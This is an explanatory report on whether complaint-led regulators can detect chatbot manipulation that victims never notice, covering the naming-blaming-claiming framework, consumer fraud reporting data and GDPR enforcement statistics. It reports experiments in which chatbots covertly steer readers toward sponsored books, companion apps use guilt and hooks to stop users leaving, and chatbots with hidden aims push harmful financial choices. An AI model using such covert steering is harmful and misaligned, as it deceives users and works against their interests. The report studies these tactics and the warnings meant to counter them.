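# Can Complaint-Driven Enforcement Catch AI Harms That Victims Never Notice?

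## What has to happen before a harm becomes a complaint?

Under complaint-driven enforcement, a regulator opens cases mainly in response to reported problems. Under proactive enforcement, the regulator itself looks for breaches of the law by testing, inspecting or sampling. A case opened without a complaint is called an own-initiative investigation, or an "ex officio" investigation in legal texts. Many authorities do some of both, but complaints often determine where they focus. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, notes that American policymakers receive millions of consumer complaints a year and use them to learn about company practices and to decide whether a company is breaking the law.

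Complaints cost an authority little to collect, and they come from people with first-hand experience of the product. However, complaint-driven enforcement depends on those people knowing that something went wrong. Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, can prevent this through conversational manipulation, which is steering a person's beliefs, feelings or choices in dialogue by means that are hidden from the person or bypass their judgement. Such manipulation can cause an unnoticed harm, meaning one whose victim does not perceive the damage, does not see its cause, or does not regard the influence as a wrong.

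Anna, an invented customer, asks an online bookshop's chatbot for a historical novel to read on holiday and mentions a family saga she enjoyed last year. The shop earns more from one title and has instructed the chatbot to favour it without saying so. The chatbot offers five novels. It describes the favoured one at length and connects it to the saga, warns that a well-reviewed rival starts slowly, and gives the other three a flat sentence each. Everything it says may be true. Anna buys the favoured novel, reads it and quite likes it.

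The tactics in this example come from an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Readers who used an ordinary search page, with sponsored books at the top, picked one 22.4% of the time, close to chance. Readers whose chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books and conceal that it was doing so picked one 40.7% of the time. The chatbot rarely gave demonstrably false praise, even when it wasn't instructed to be subtle. Its caveats about the other books predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than anything it wrote in favour of the sponsored one, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the tactics. If the caveats do influence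 choices, much of the evidence of steering is in the descriptions of books that the customer has already passed over.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) gives the standard account in the sociology of law of what has to happen, in order, before a regulator hears from Anna. A person must first recognise an experience as injurious, which the paper calls naming. The person must then attribute the injury to someone else's fault and believe that something might be done about it, which is blaming. The next step is claiming, when the person takes the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asks for a remedy.

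Their example is asbestosis. For years, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. Naming happened when they came to see the breathlessness as a disease, and blaming when a worker held the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. To complain to a regulator, the injured person must also know that an authority exists and think it worth approaching.

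Felstiner and colleagues argue that most of the attrition happens early, before any institution is involved. In their hypothetical population near a nuclear test site, 30% will develop cancer but only 10% know that they are sick. A complaints office could hear from at most a third of the people affected, and even they would first have to work out whom to blame. If they are right, simpler forms, lower fees and free legal help mostly benefit people who have already got through the earlier steps, because these reforms only make the last step, complaining, easier.

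Evidence on naming is thin because, as the three scholars acknowledge, asking people about symptoms changes what they perceive. Surveys of disputes have the same weakness, and *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* concedes that many unperceived injuries cannot enter the data. In some cases, though, researchers can find injuries that the victims haven't noticed, for example by reading house buyers' loan contracts to see which are unfair.

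Later scholars have also questioned whether the steps happen in a fixed order. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reviewed 572 articles that apply or cite the framework and found a less orderly process, in which institutions, culture and the people around the injured party all affect whether a problem becomes a legal case. Someone may vaguely suspect a company before working out what they lost.

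### Where a harm drops out of sight

In the case as told so far, Anna does not notice the damage. She has a book she likes and never learns which one she would have chosen from an even-handed list.

Suppose instead that she finds the novel dull and gives up after fifty pages. She notices the harm but not its cause. She will probably blame her own taste, because she remembers choosing the book herself. More is at stake with a loan or an insurance policy, where a customer may discover that she is paying too much and still think her own carelessness is the reason.

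Anna may also notice the chatbot promoting one title but not regard this as a wrong, since shops have always pushed some goods harder than others. She would then have no grievance to report. Salvi and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. They told participants which books had been sponsored, then let them reconsider whether to keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, and the large majority of those who had first kept their book did so again. This is weak evidence about whether they felt wronged, because a reader can resent the method and still want the book, and a dollar is a small inducement.

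These differences affect whether informing the public would lead to more complaints. Telling Anna that the shop had a stake in her choice could help her explain a disappointing purchase, but it would change little if she already suspected this and did not mind.

### Advice as a credence good

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Economists contrast them with search goods and experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, because a buyer can inspect them in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, because a buyer learns its quality by drinking it.

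Car repair is the usual example of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that if a garage replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the customer can see that the problem is gone but can't tell whether she needed the more expensive repair. She may not know whether the garage did the work on the bill. The same survey mentions a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may differ in health as well as in knowledge, so the gap only suggests unnecessary surgery. Still, researchers found it by comparing groups, whereas a patient who recovers well from an operation she did not need has no obvious reason to complain.

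Chatbot advice can also be hard to evaluate. Erlei (2025) argues in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that when people rely on a language model as their main source of expert knowledge, they cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. Even a specialist needs outside information to judge the advice. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) sets out a procedure for assessing recommendations, using the example of a parent who wants a family car. Judging whether a recommended car is suitable requires accurate facts about the car and knowledge of what the parent needs, and the conversation alone does not supply both.

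Few users seem to do this checking. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority verified the advice, for example by comparing answers from several models. Others acted on it because it read like a lawyer's advice and had a reassuring tone. People who post about their legal troubles are not a random sample, and they may well be more careful than those who never ask anyone.

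Some chatbot output is not a credence good, because users can check it themselves. They can taste the result of a recipe or visit a shop to confirm its opening hours. Anna can only partly check her novel recommendation. She finds out whether she enjoyed the book, but not whether the chatbot ranked the five books with her interests in mind. Motorists sometimes protect themselves by asking the mechanic to leave the old part in the boot. Anna has nothing similar to ask for, because she can't see the shop's instructions to the chatbot.

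### The chain as a product

The steps from harm to complaint can be put into a simple formula:

complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share of those who identify the cause × share of those who complain

Each share applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. The table below works through two cases with invented figures.

| | Steered by a chatbot | Wrongly billed |
|---|---|---|
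| People harmed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who notice | 10% | 95% |
| Share of those who identify the cause | 20% | 90% |
| Share of those who complain | 5% | 5% |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 42,750 |

Each practice harms a million people, and one in twenty of those who understand what happened complains. Yet the regulator receives almost 43 times as many complaints about billing as about steering. A total of 1,000 complaints would correspond to a million steered users, or to about 23,400 wrongly billed ones. The regulator therefore cannot use complaint counts to rank harms by size unless it has an independent estimate of the share of victims who complain about each.

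Making it easier to complain does not close the gap. If the last share doubled to 10% in both columns, the regulator would receive 2,000 complaints about steering and 85,500 about billing. Raising the share of steered users who notice from 10% to 50% instead would increase steering complaints more, to 5,000.

The example simplifies in several ways. The last share in the chatbot column would probably fall below 5% if it accounted for people who see the influence but do not mind it. The example also treats billing errors as easy to spot, but *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that companies selling access to language models can exploit customers' inability to verify what they are charged for. The shares can also change together, since one newspaper article about the bookshop might lead thousands of customers to notice the steering and identify its cause on the same day. Finally,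 the formula counts people without accounting for how badly each was harmed.

### How often aware victims complain

Experiments can estimate how many people notice a chatbot's influence, but the best evidence for the last share comes from consumer fraud, where surveys reach people who can describe what happened to them. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) pooled three surveys sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017 by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In about 45% of cases, the victim complained to someone other than family and friends. Most of these complaints went to a party to the transaction. Thirty percent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider, while fewer than 3% complained to any government body.

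The complaint rate varied with the type of fraud. Of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought fraudulent computer repairs or credit card insurance. This pattern fits the account of credence goods, because an unexpected charge shows up on a statement, while a worthless repair can pass for a real one. However, the frauds also differ in other ways.

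Reporting rates are higher in Australia, but most victims of online fraud there still do not report it. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) covers 10,593 internet users. Of those who were victims of online fraud or a scam in the previous year, 13.7% made an official report to the police or to ReportCyber, the national reporting portal. Among those who lost money, 23.3% did. The reporting rate for house break-ins in Australia is 75%, perhaps because insurers often require a police report. Of the fraud and scam victims who did not report, about a fifth did not know that they could report to these bodies, and a similar share thought that nothing would come of it. Another 16% felt ashamed or embarrassed, and 11.6% did not know or think that the incident was a crime.

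Raval measured the whole chain from harm to complaint by comparing the number of victims with the number of complaints in nine completed law enforcement actions for which the FTC had the companies' own customer databases. The databases list everyone affected, including people who never realised that anything was wrong. Complaint rates ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims. The lowest rate was for a company whose 12.3 million victims lost roughly $40 to $90 each and filed 4,271 complaints in total. The highest was for a bogus business opportunity that cost 1,801 people about $2,800 each. A steered purchase like Anna's looks much more like the case with the lowest rate.

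Two of the nine cases show the ranking problem. A scheme selling dietary supplements had about 681,000 victims and drew 650 complaints, while a scheme involving computer security scans had about 304,000 victims and drew 1,062. The average loss was also higher in the supplements case, at around $90 against $60, so a regulator who ranked cases by complaint counts would have put the smaller harm first.

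Complaints also underrepresent victims in areas with more Black or Hispanic residents. After adjusting for other area characteristics, Raval found that the complaint rate fell by 61% relative to the victim rate as the share of Black residents rose from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. He proposes weighting complaints to correct for this, so that one from a majority-Black area would count about twice as much as one from the median postal area. Calculating these weights requires a list of victims, which he had only because the FTC had already pursued these companies.

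## Do people notice when a chatbot steers them?

Raval could follow the path from harm to complaint because he had lists of everyone the companies had cheated. Experimenters have an equivalent list because they decide which participants a chatbot will steer, and they can ask them what they noticed. Results so far suggest that few people notice subtle steering, and that many who do notice it go along with it anyway.

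### What readers noticed in the bookshop

Salvi and colleagues built five versions of their bookshop and gave each of the 2,012 readers one. One version was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026 and showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The neutral chatbot listed the sponsored book first but gave every title its catalogue description. The persuasive chatbot had instructions to talk readers into the sponsored book. The labelled chatbot had the same instructions, but a "Sponsored" tag appeared beside the promoted books, and the researchers warned readers in advance that the chatbot would promote some products. The concealed chatbot, the closest to the one in Anna's bookshop, had instructions to persuade readers without letting them notice.

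After choosing a book, readers said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Of the books they named, share really sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
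| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average detection accuracy across all readers of each version. A reader's detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, so a reader who names two books and is right about one scores 50%. A reader who reported no bias scores zero. The average is therefore not quite the share of people who caught the chatbot. For the concealed version, the share who named at least one sponsored book must be between 9.5% and 14.6%.

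More than 85% of readers reported no bias in the concealed chatbot. Those who did notice its steering were usually right about which books it was pushing. The number of readers persuaded did not differ significantly across the five models used to run the chatbot.

Users of the neutral chatbot reported bias almost as often as users of the concealed chatbot, and the gap of about four percentage points could be due to chance. If every user who perceived bias complained, an authority would receive 107 complaints per 1,000 users of the neutral chatbot and 146 per 1,000 users of the concealed one. The authority could hardly tell from those totals which chatbot was secretly steering its users.

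The content of the complaints would be more useful. Users of the concealed chatbot who suspected something identified the sponsored books much more often than suspicious users of the search page, whose guesses were close to chance. A real shop would also promote the same few titles to everybody, whereas the researchers drew the sponsored books at random for each reader. An authority that compared complaints might therefore see the same titles repeatedly. But this would require many people to complain about a novel, and Raval's figures suggest that very few would over such a small loss.

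The 14.6% figure probably overstates how many customers would become suspicious unprompted. The survey asked directly about bias, and as Felstiner and colleagues warned, asking people about a problem changes what they perceive. Participants had also agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which may have put them on their guard. But the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, so they couldn't check the chatbot's descriptions against reviews as an ordinary customer might.

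The openly persuasive chatbot sold sponsored books to 61.2% of its users, compared with 40.7% for the concealed one, but it drew more reports of bias. A company that did not fear complaints would do better with the open version. If regulators relied mainly on complaints to catch it, the company would have a reason to switch to the concealed version, which fewer people notice.

### Why labels did so little

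Telling people which products the shop is promoting is the obvious remedy, but it did not clearly help in the experiment. Sponsored products made up 55.5% of choices with the "Sponsored" tags and the advance warning, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The tags did not change how the chatbot argued, except that it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

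About six in ten readers of the labelled version reported no bias, even though the researchers had warned them and the tags were visible. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers noticed the tag but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. They may have read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book, not as a reason to doubt the unflattering remarks about the other four. Some readers may also have understood the promotion but would not call it bias, because the shop had been open about it. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but neither kind of reader seems likely to complain.

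### One in three, and nobody knows which

Some of the people who chose a sponsored book from the concealed chatbot would have chosen one anyway. The neutral chatbot gives an estimate of how many. Out of 1,000 customers, 407 choose a sponsored book from the concealed chatbot and 268 from the neutral one. If the steering put nobody off, those 268 are all among the 407, and the remaining 139 made their choice because of the steering:

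(40.7 − 26.8) / 40.7 = 13.9 / 40.7 ≈ 0.34

So about a third of the customers who chose a sponsored book did so because the chatbot steered them.

The estimate of one in three assumes that the steering put nobody off, but the chatbot's enthusiasm may have made a few readers suspicious of a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen. If that happened to 30 in every 1,000 people, the chatbot must have won over 169 people instead of 139 to reach the same total, and those 169 are 42% of the people who chose a sponsored book. Dropping this assumption can therefore only raise the estimate. The percentages alone set no upper limit, since they are compatible with a chatbot that put off all 268 people who would have chosen a sponsored book without it and won over 407 others, although nobody would expect that.

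The estimate is also imprecise. The researchers estimate the gap between the two versions at 13.8 points, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 22.8. Dividing the ends of that interval by 40.7 gives a share between about an eighth and somewhat more than half. They tested the neutral chatbot in January 2026 and the concealed one in February, so the calculation assumes that the readers they recruited in the two months were alike. The share also depends on what the shop would have used instead. If the alternative is the search page, it rises to 45%.

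None of this helps Anna find out whether she is one of the 139. She would remember reading about the novel, liking the description and picking it whether or not the chatbot had changed her choice. The researchers could not tell her either, because each reader used only one version of the shop. A full transcript would show what the chatbot wrote, but not which book she would have chosen from an even-handed list.

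Felstiner and colleagues' hypothetical population near a nuclear test site is in a similar position. Comparing it with people elsewhere can reveal how many extra cancers there are, but a patient usually can't show that hers is one of them. Anna could at most complain that the shop's chatbot had been pushing a book and that this might have affected her. To measure the damage from this practice, an authority would need to compare many customers who were steered with many who weren't.

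### Which goodbyes people resent

Companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support, have a different reason to steer people. Many earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye.

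The researchers began with an audit of six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with each companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies per app and sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

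The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it and to speak badly of it or warn others.

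| Reply to the user's goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit | Intention to warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Remark that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Demand for an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |
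| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but some caused much more resentment than others. Grabbing and pleading made people want to leave the app and warn others about it. Hinting at one more thing to say held people the longest, and it made them no more likely to quit or warn others than a neutral farewell did.

People who read the hint rated it, like all the other tactics, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, so they recognised it to some degree. But they did not mind it enough to do anything, and since they did not regard it as a wrong, they had no grievance to report.

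After the chat experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of the companion's farewell on Reddit, and others joined in to call the chatbot clingy or possessive. This spontaneous reaction fits the ratings. But roughly half of the manipulative replies in the audit used one of the two tactics that caused little resentment, the hint and the remark about leaving too soon. An authority that learned about companion apps from angry users would hear mostly about the other half. However, the ratings come from people who read a single message and imagined themselves as users, and somebody who gets the same hint every evening may come to resent it.

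Before chatbots were common, the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) found a similar pattern in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into acting. According to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the research, many participants inadvertently signed up for identity-theft protection they did not want. They believed they would have to pay with their own money, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception afterwards. Mild dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups, and aggressive ones roughly quadrupled them. The article also reports that people who saw the mild version were less likely to react with anger.

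In both the sign-up experiment and the bookshop, the gentler method persuaded fewer people than the blunt one. In the companion apps, however, the tactic that people resented least also worked best. Companies may therefore sometimes be able to manipulate people effectively without drawing complaints.

### Noticing and resisting

Software might detect manipulation that people miss. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI Watchdog* with an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate program detects a manipulative message. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a work presentation. At ten points in the two conversations, the chatbot flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, introduced a topic they had not raised, or encouraged something harmful. Each time, participants decided whether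 to follow its suggestion, and they could also flag any message that looked manipulative.

Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and warnings did not change this. But one kind of warning did change what people chose. Participants who saw a dismissible warning as the manipulation happened followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for those who saw no warning. The gap was wider when they chose between two real hotels. Half of the unwarned participants picked the hotel the chatbot praised, which had lower ratings and a higher price, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

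Yet these warned participants flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, hardly more than the 3.7% in the unwarned group, and did not report more manipulation when asked at the end. They may have flagged so few partly because they saw no point in flagging a message they had just been warned about, but that doesn't explain their answers to the final question, which took no initiative to answer. The warnings seem to have made people more cautious without making them more aware of what the chatbot was doing.

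People can also notice that a chatbot is steering them and still go along with it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories more than any other tactic, at 14%, yet followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an earlier shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, in which people who correctly saw that an assistant was steering them often bought the promoted product anyway. Resisting a suggestion protects the person in the conversation, but people can only report steering they recognize. A warning could therefore reduce harm without changing the number of complaints a regulator receives.

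The experiment has several weaknesses. Each group had only 30 people, so finding no difference in flagging rules out only a large one. Participants didn't actually pay for a hotel or give the presentation. The experiment also had no group with an honest chatbot, which makes the 71.7% hard to interpret, because people take a lot of advice from chatbots anyway. In a national trial that the paper cites, up to 79% of people followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one conversation. Some of the advice that the warnings discouraged may have been good.

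More elaborate warnings did not work better. When participants had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed the chatbot's steer 63% of the time. When they read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, they followed it about 60% of the time. Neither rate differed reliably from the rate with no dog.

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran a larger test with more detailed warnings. They asked 488 people to rate how true various statements were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then sought advice on the topic of one statement from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asks about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a small tag on each manipulative reply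 that labelled it as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and they could open the tag to read about the tactic and its aim.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Warned participants also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 among those who weren't warned. The warnings had a smaller effect on whether people planned to act on the advice, so again, people who saw through an adviser did not always reject its advice.

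The researchers classified 1,927 messages from the warned participants and found no resistance in 40.5%. In 28.4%, participants argued with the substance of the advice, for example by asking for evidence or explaining why it did not fit their situation. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%, although an on-screen notice had told them that it might be manipulating them. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, most of them never reached the blaming stage. However, someone who stays polite to the chatbot could still report the company to an authority afterwards.

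These warnings drew on a plan that ordinary users don't see, in which the chatbot stated before each reply which tactic it would use and why. The researchers had first tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, while a language model doing the same task hardly agreed with them at all. The program behind the barking dog worked from the text and matched the researchers' script about 80% of the time, but it only had to recognise five types of manipulation planted by the script.

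A shop that conceals its sponsorship deals has no reason to show its customers the chatbot's plan. Independent software could warn them without the shop's help, but it would have to judge subtle cases from the wording, and Smith and colleagues failed at that. In their early interviews, one person who had tried the warnings recalled feeling that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Without a warning to explain it, that feeling would be hard to turn into a complaint that an authority could investigate.

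### Is a contented user harmed?

Many steered customers are satisfied, as Anna is with her novel, so it is reasonable to ask whether they were harmed. In the bookshop experiment, readers who used a persuasive chatbot kept their chosen book, instead of taking a dollar, about as often as readers who used the search page. Readers who used the chatbots also rated their overall experience more highly than those who used the search page. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, because the researchers picked them at random from the titles that best matched each request. If the chatbot told the truth and the customer is pleased, a regulator may have more urgent cases to pursue.

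This objection is sound in some cases, but satisfaction is a poor way to tell which ones. The dollar offer measured whether readers preferred their book to a dollar, not whether they preferred it to the book they would have chosen from an even-handed list. A reader who weighs five suitable novels fairly will tend to choose the one that suits her best, while a reader steered towards a random one will on average get a less suitable book. Both may enjoy what they read, but the harm is the difference between the two books, which neither reader sees. That difference may be trivial for novels, but the same reasoning applies to mortgages and medical treatments.

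Experiments in which some options are clearly better than others avoid this difficulty. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with a chatbot. Each decision had an option that the researchers had identified as best. Participants whose chatbot was manipulative were significantly more likely to shift their preferences towards harmful options than those whose chatbot was neutral. Smith and colleagues note that a chatbot with a hidden objective produced this effect even without instructions about which tactics to use. A person who ends up with the worse financial option is worse off however she feels about it. The emotional decisions are more open to dispute, since people can reasonably disagree about how best to deal with low self-esteem or pressure from friends.

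Some of the satisfaction also depends on not knowing about the sponsorship. After Salvi and colleagues revealed it, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five points among users of the persuasive chatbots, 3.2 points among users of the neutral chatbot, and a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among users of the search page. Only about 38% of the people with persuasive chatbots had kept their book in the first place, so roughly one keeper in eight gave it up. Readers of the labelled version changed their minds just as often, which suggests that they learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the tags. The seven in eight who still kept their book are the best evidence for the objection, even if some of them resented the method.

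People who stayed on companion apps after a manipulative goodbye were often not noticeably enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues repeated their test of one such goodbye, in which the chatbot hints that it has one more thing to say, with 1,160 people. Those who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but they didn't rate continuing the conversation as any more enjoyable. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the earlier experiment in which people had replied to a manipulative goodbye. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

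If a chatbot promotes a product that is as good as the alternatives and costs the same, and customers who learn of the promotion do not mind, an authority has little to put right for the individual customer. But the authority cannot identify these cases from a lack of complaints, because customers who unknowingly got a bad deal do not complain either.

### What months of use might change

All of these experiments were short. Readers spent a median of eleven minutes in the bookshop, and the companion chats lasted fifteen minutes plus any time people added after saying goodbye. Many people use the same chatbot every day for months, and it is unclear whether this would make them more or less likely to notice steering.

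Single-session experiments cannot show how many users would notice the steering over repeated use. Suppose one user in ten notices it in a single session. If every user has an independent one-in-ten chance each time, 65% will have noticed it at least once after ten sessions. If the same tenth of users notice it every time and the others never do, the figure after ten sessions is still 10%. Repeated use may also reveal patterns that no single conversation does, such as every recommendation coming from the same publisher. But users who have grown to trust the chatbot may stop looking. Salvi and colleagues expect that repeated use could either strengthen the persuasion or make customers sceptical.

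The findings on companion apps may be especially hard to generalize. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed in the fifteen-minute conversations, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that it would, because people usually feel guilty towards those they are close to. A chatbot's plea not to leave may sound less absurd after a year of nightly conversations, and a user who is attached to the companion might give in to the same words that annoyed the participants. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of earlier conversation, but both are far shorter than a long relationship. The researchers also did not study adolescents, who make up a large share of companion users.

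The size of the harm is equally uncertain because Smith and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the conversation. A shift of 15 points might fade within a week or grow as the chatbot returns to the subject. The benefit of warnings might also fade, since people learn to dismiss alerts they see often.

A long experiment could answer some of these questions, but researchers would have to manipulate people's decisions about money or relationships for months. Few ethics committees would allow that without informed consent, and participants who had consented would be watching for the manipulation. Researchers will therefore have to study the effects of long use mainly through records of conversations that people had for their own reasons.

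## What has complaint-led enforcement of the GDPR caught?

Experiments can measure how many people notice a chatbot's steering, but not what an authority would do with their complaints. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, provides a long record of complaint-driven enforcement. Authorities receive over 100,000 complaints under it every year. Companies handle much of this data out of sight, so people have little chance of noticing many breaches of the GDPR.

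### A duty to answer and a power to look

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who believes that a company or public body has misused their data can complain to a data protection authority, the national body that enforces the regulation. Article 57(1)(f) obliges the authority to handle the complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant about the progress and outcome within a reasonable period. The authority can also investigate on its own initiative. In either case, it can demand information and enter premises, and if it finds a breach it can issue a reprimand, order changes, ban the use of the data or impose a fine.

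People can take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint, but nobody has a comparable claim when it fails to investigate a practice that no one has reported.

Under the rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a complainant is entitled to a proper investigation and an answer, but not to a punishment. In *Land Hessen* (2024), an employee of a German savings bank had looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank discovered this but did not tell the customer, who could complain only because he found out some other way. The CJEU held that an authority does not have to impose a fine or use its other corrective powers for every breach, and may hold back if the company has already taken the necessary measures itself. In an earlier case about a credit agency, *UF and AB v Land Hessen*, the court held that national courts can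 fully review an authority's decision on a complaint.

### About one case in eighty ends in a fine

The privacy group noyb, which brings complaints and lawsuits against companies, analysed the authorities' official statistics for 2018 to 2023. In noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), the rates range from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. (DPA stands for data protection authority.)

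The overall figure is plausible. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) lists over 6,680 fines and over 20,000 own-initiative investigations in total, and over 100,000 complaints a year. That comes to roughly 570,000 cases over the five and a half years to late 2023, of which about 1.2% led to a fine.

However, this rate describes only what happens once an authority has a case. The number of unreported breaches is unknown, because nobody has a list of breaches like the customer databases that Raval used. An authority could impose a fine in every case it opened and still miss most of the breaches in its country.

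Authorities also differ widely in how they use fines. The table combines noyb's rates with 2025 fines from *Clarity in action*, the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate their work.

| Authority | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Average fine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 542 | €468,953 | €865 |
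| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 81 | €782,532 | €9,661 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | €530,773,000 | €132.7 million |
| France | 0.10% | 84 | €486,854,500 | €5.8 million |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 4 | €1,205,000 | €301,250 |

The EDPB gives two totals for fines in 2025, €1,145,760,374 in its text and €1,160,958,216 in its table. The percentages here use the second, which matches the sum of the national figures. Slovakia issued a quarter of the year's 2,161 fines but only 0.04% of their total value. Ireland and France accounted for 88% of the value. Ireland's share is large because many big technology companies have their main EU base there, so the Irish authority leads their cross-border cases.

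None of these figures separates fines that resulted from a complaint from those that resulted from an own-initiative investigation. noyb counts both kinds of case together, and the EDPB lists only the number and value of each authority's fines. The European Commission asks authorities how their large cross-border investigations began, but it collects the answers in strict confidence. So the public statistics can't show whether complaints or own-initiative investigations uncover the more serious breaches. That evidence has to come from the authorities' staff and from individual cases.

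### How complaints crowd out other work

The European Commission's figures work out to about 3,600 own-initiative investigations a year, or one for every 28 complaints. The true number is somewhat higher, because the national figures in the EDPB's *Contribution* (2023) to the Commission's report include none for Italy.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked the authorities about this imbalance for its report *GDPR in practice* (2024). It held 70 interviews with staff at all 27 member states' authorities between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, it separately interviewed the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and one who handled complaints, investigations or sanctions.

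Most interviewees said the duty to process every complaint took resources away from own-initiative investigations. Many of the complaints were minor, and most interviewees mentioned disputes about a neighbour's security camera. Some said their authority had no resources for own-initiative investigations of risky data use. One described the work as "dealing with trees, instead of the forest". Several also wanted to investigate more of what happens online. One said people "can't complain about that because they don't know at all".

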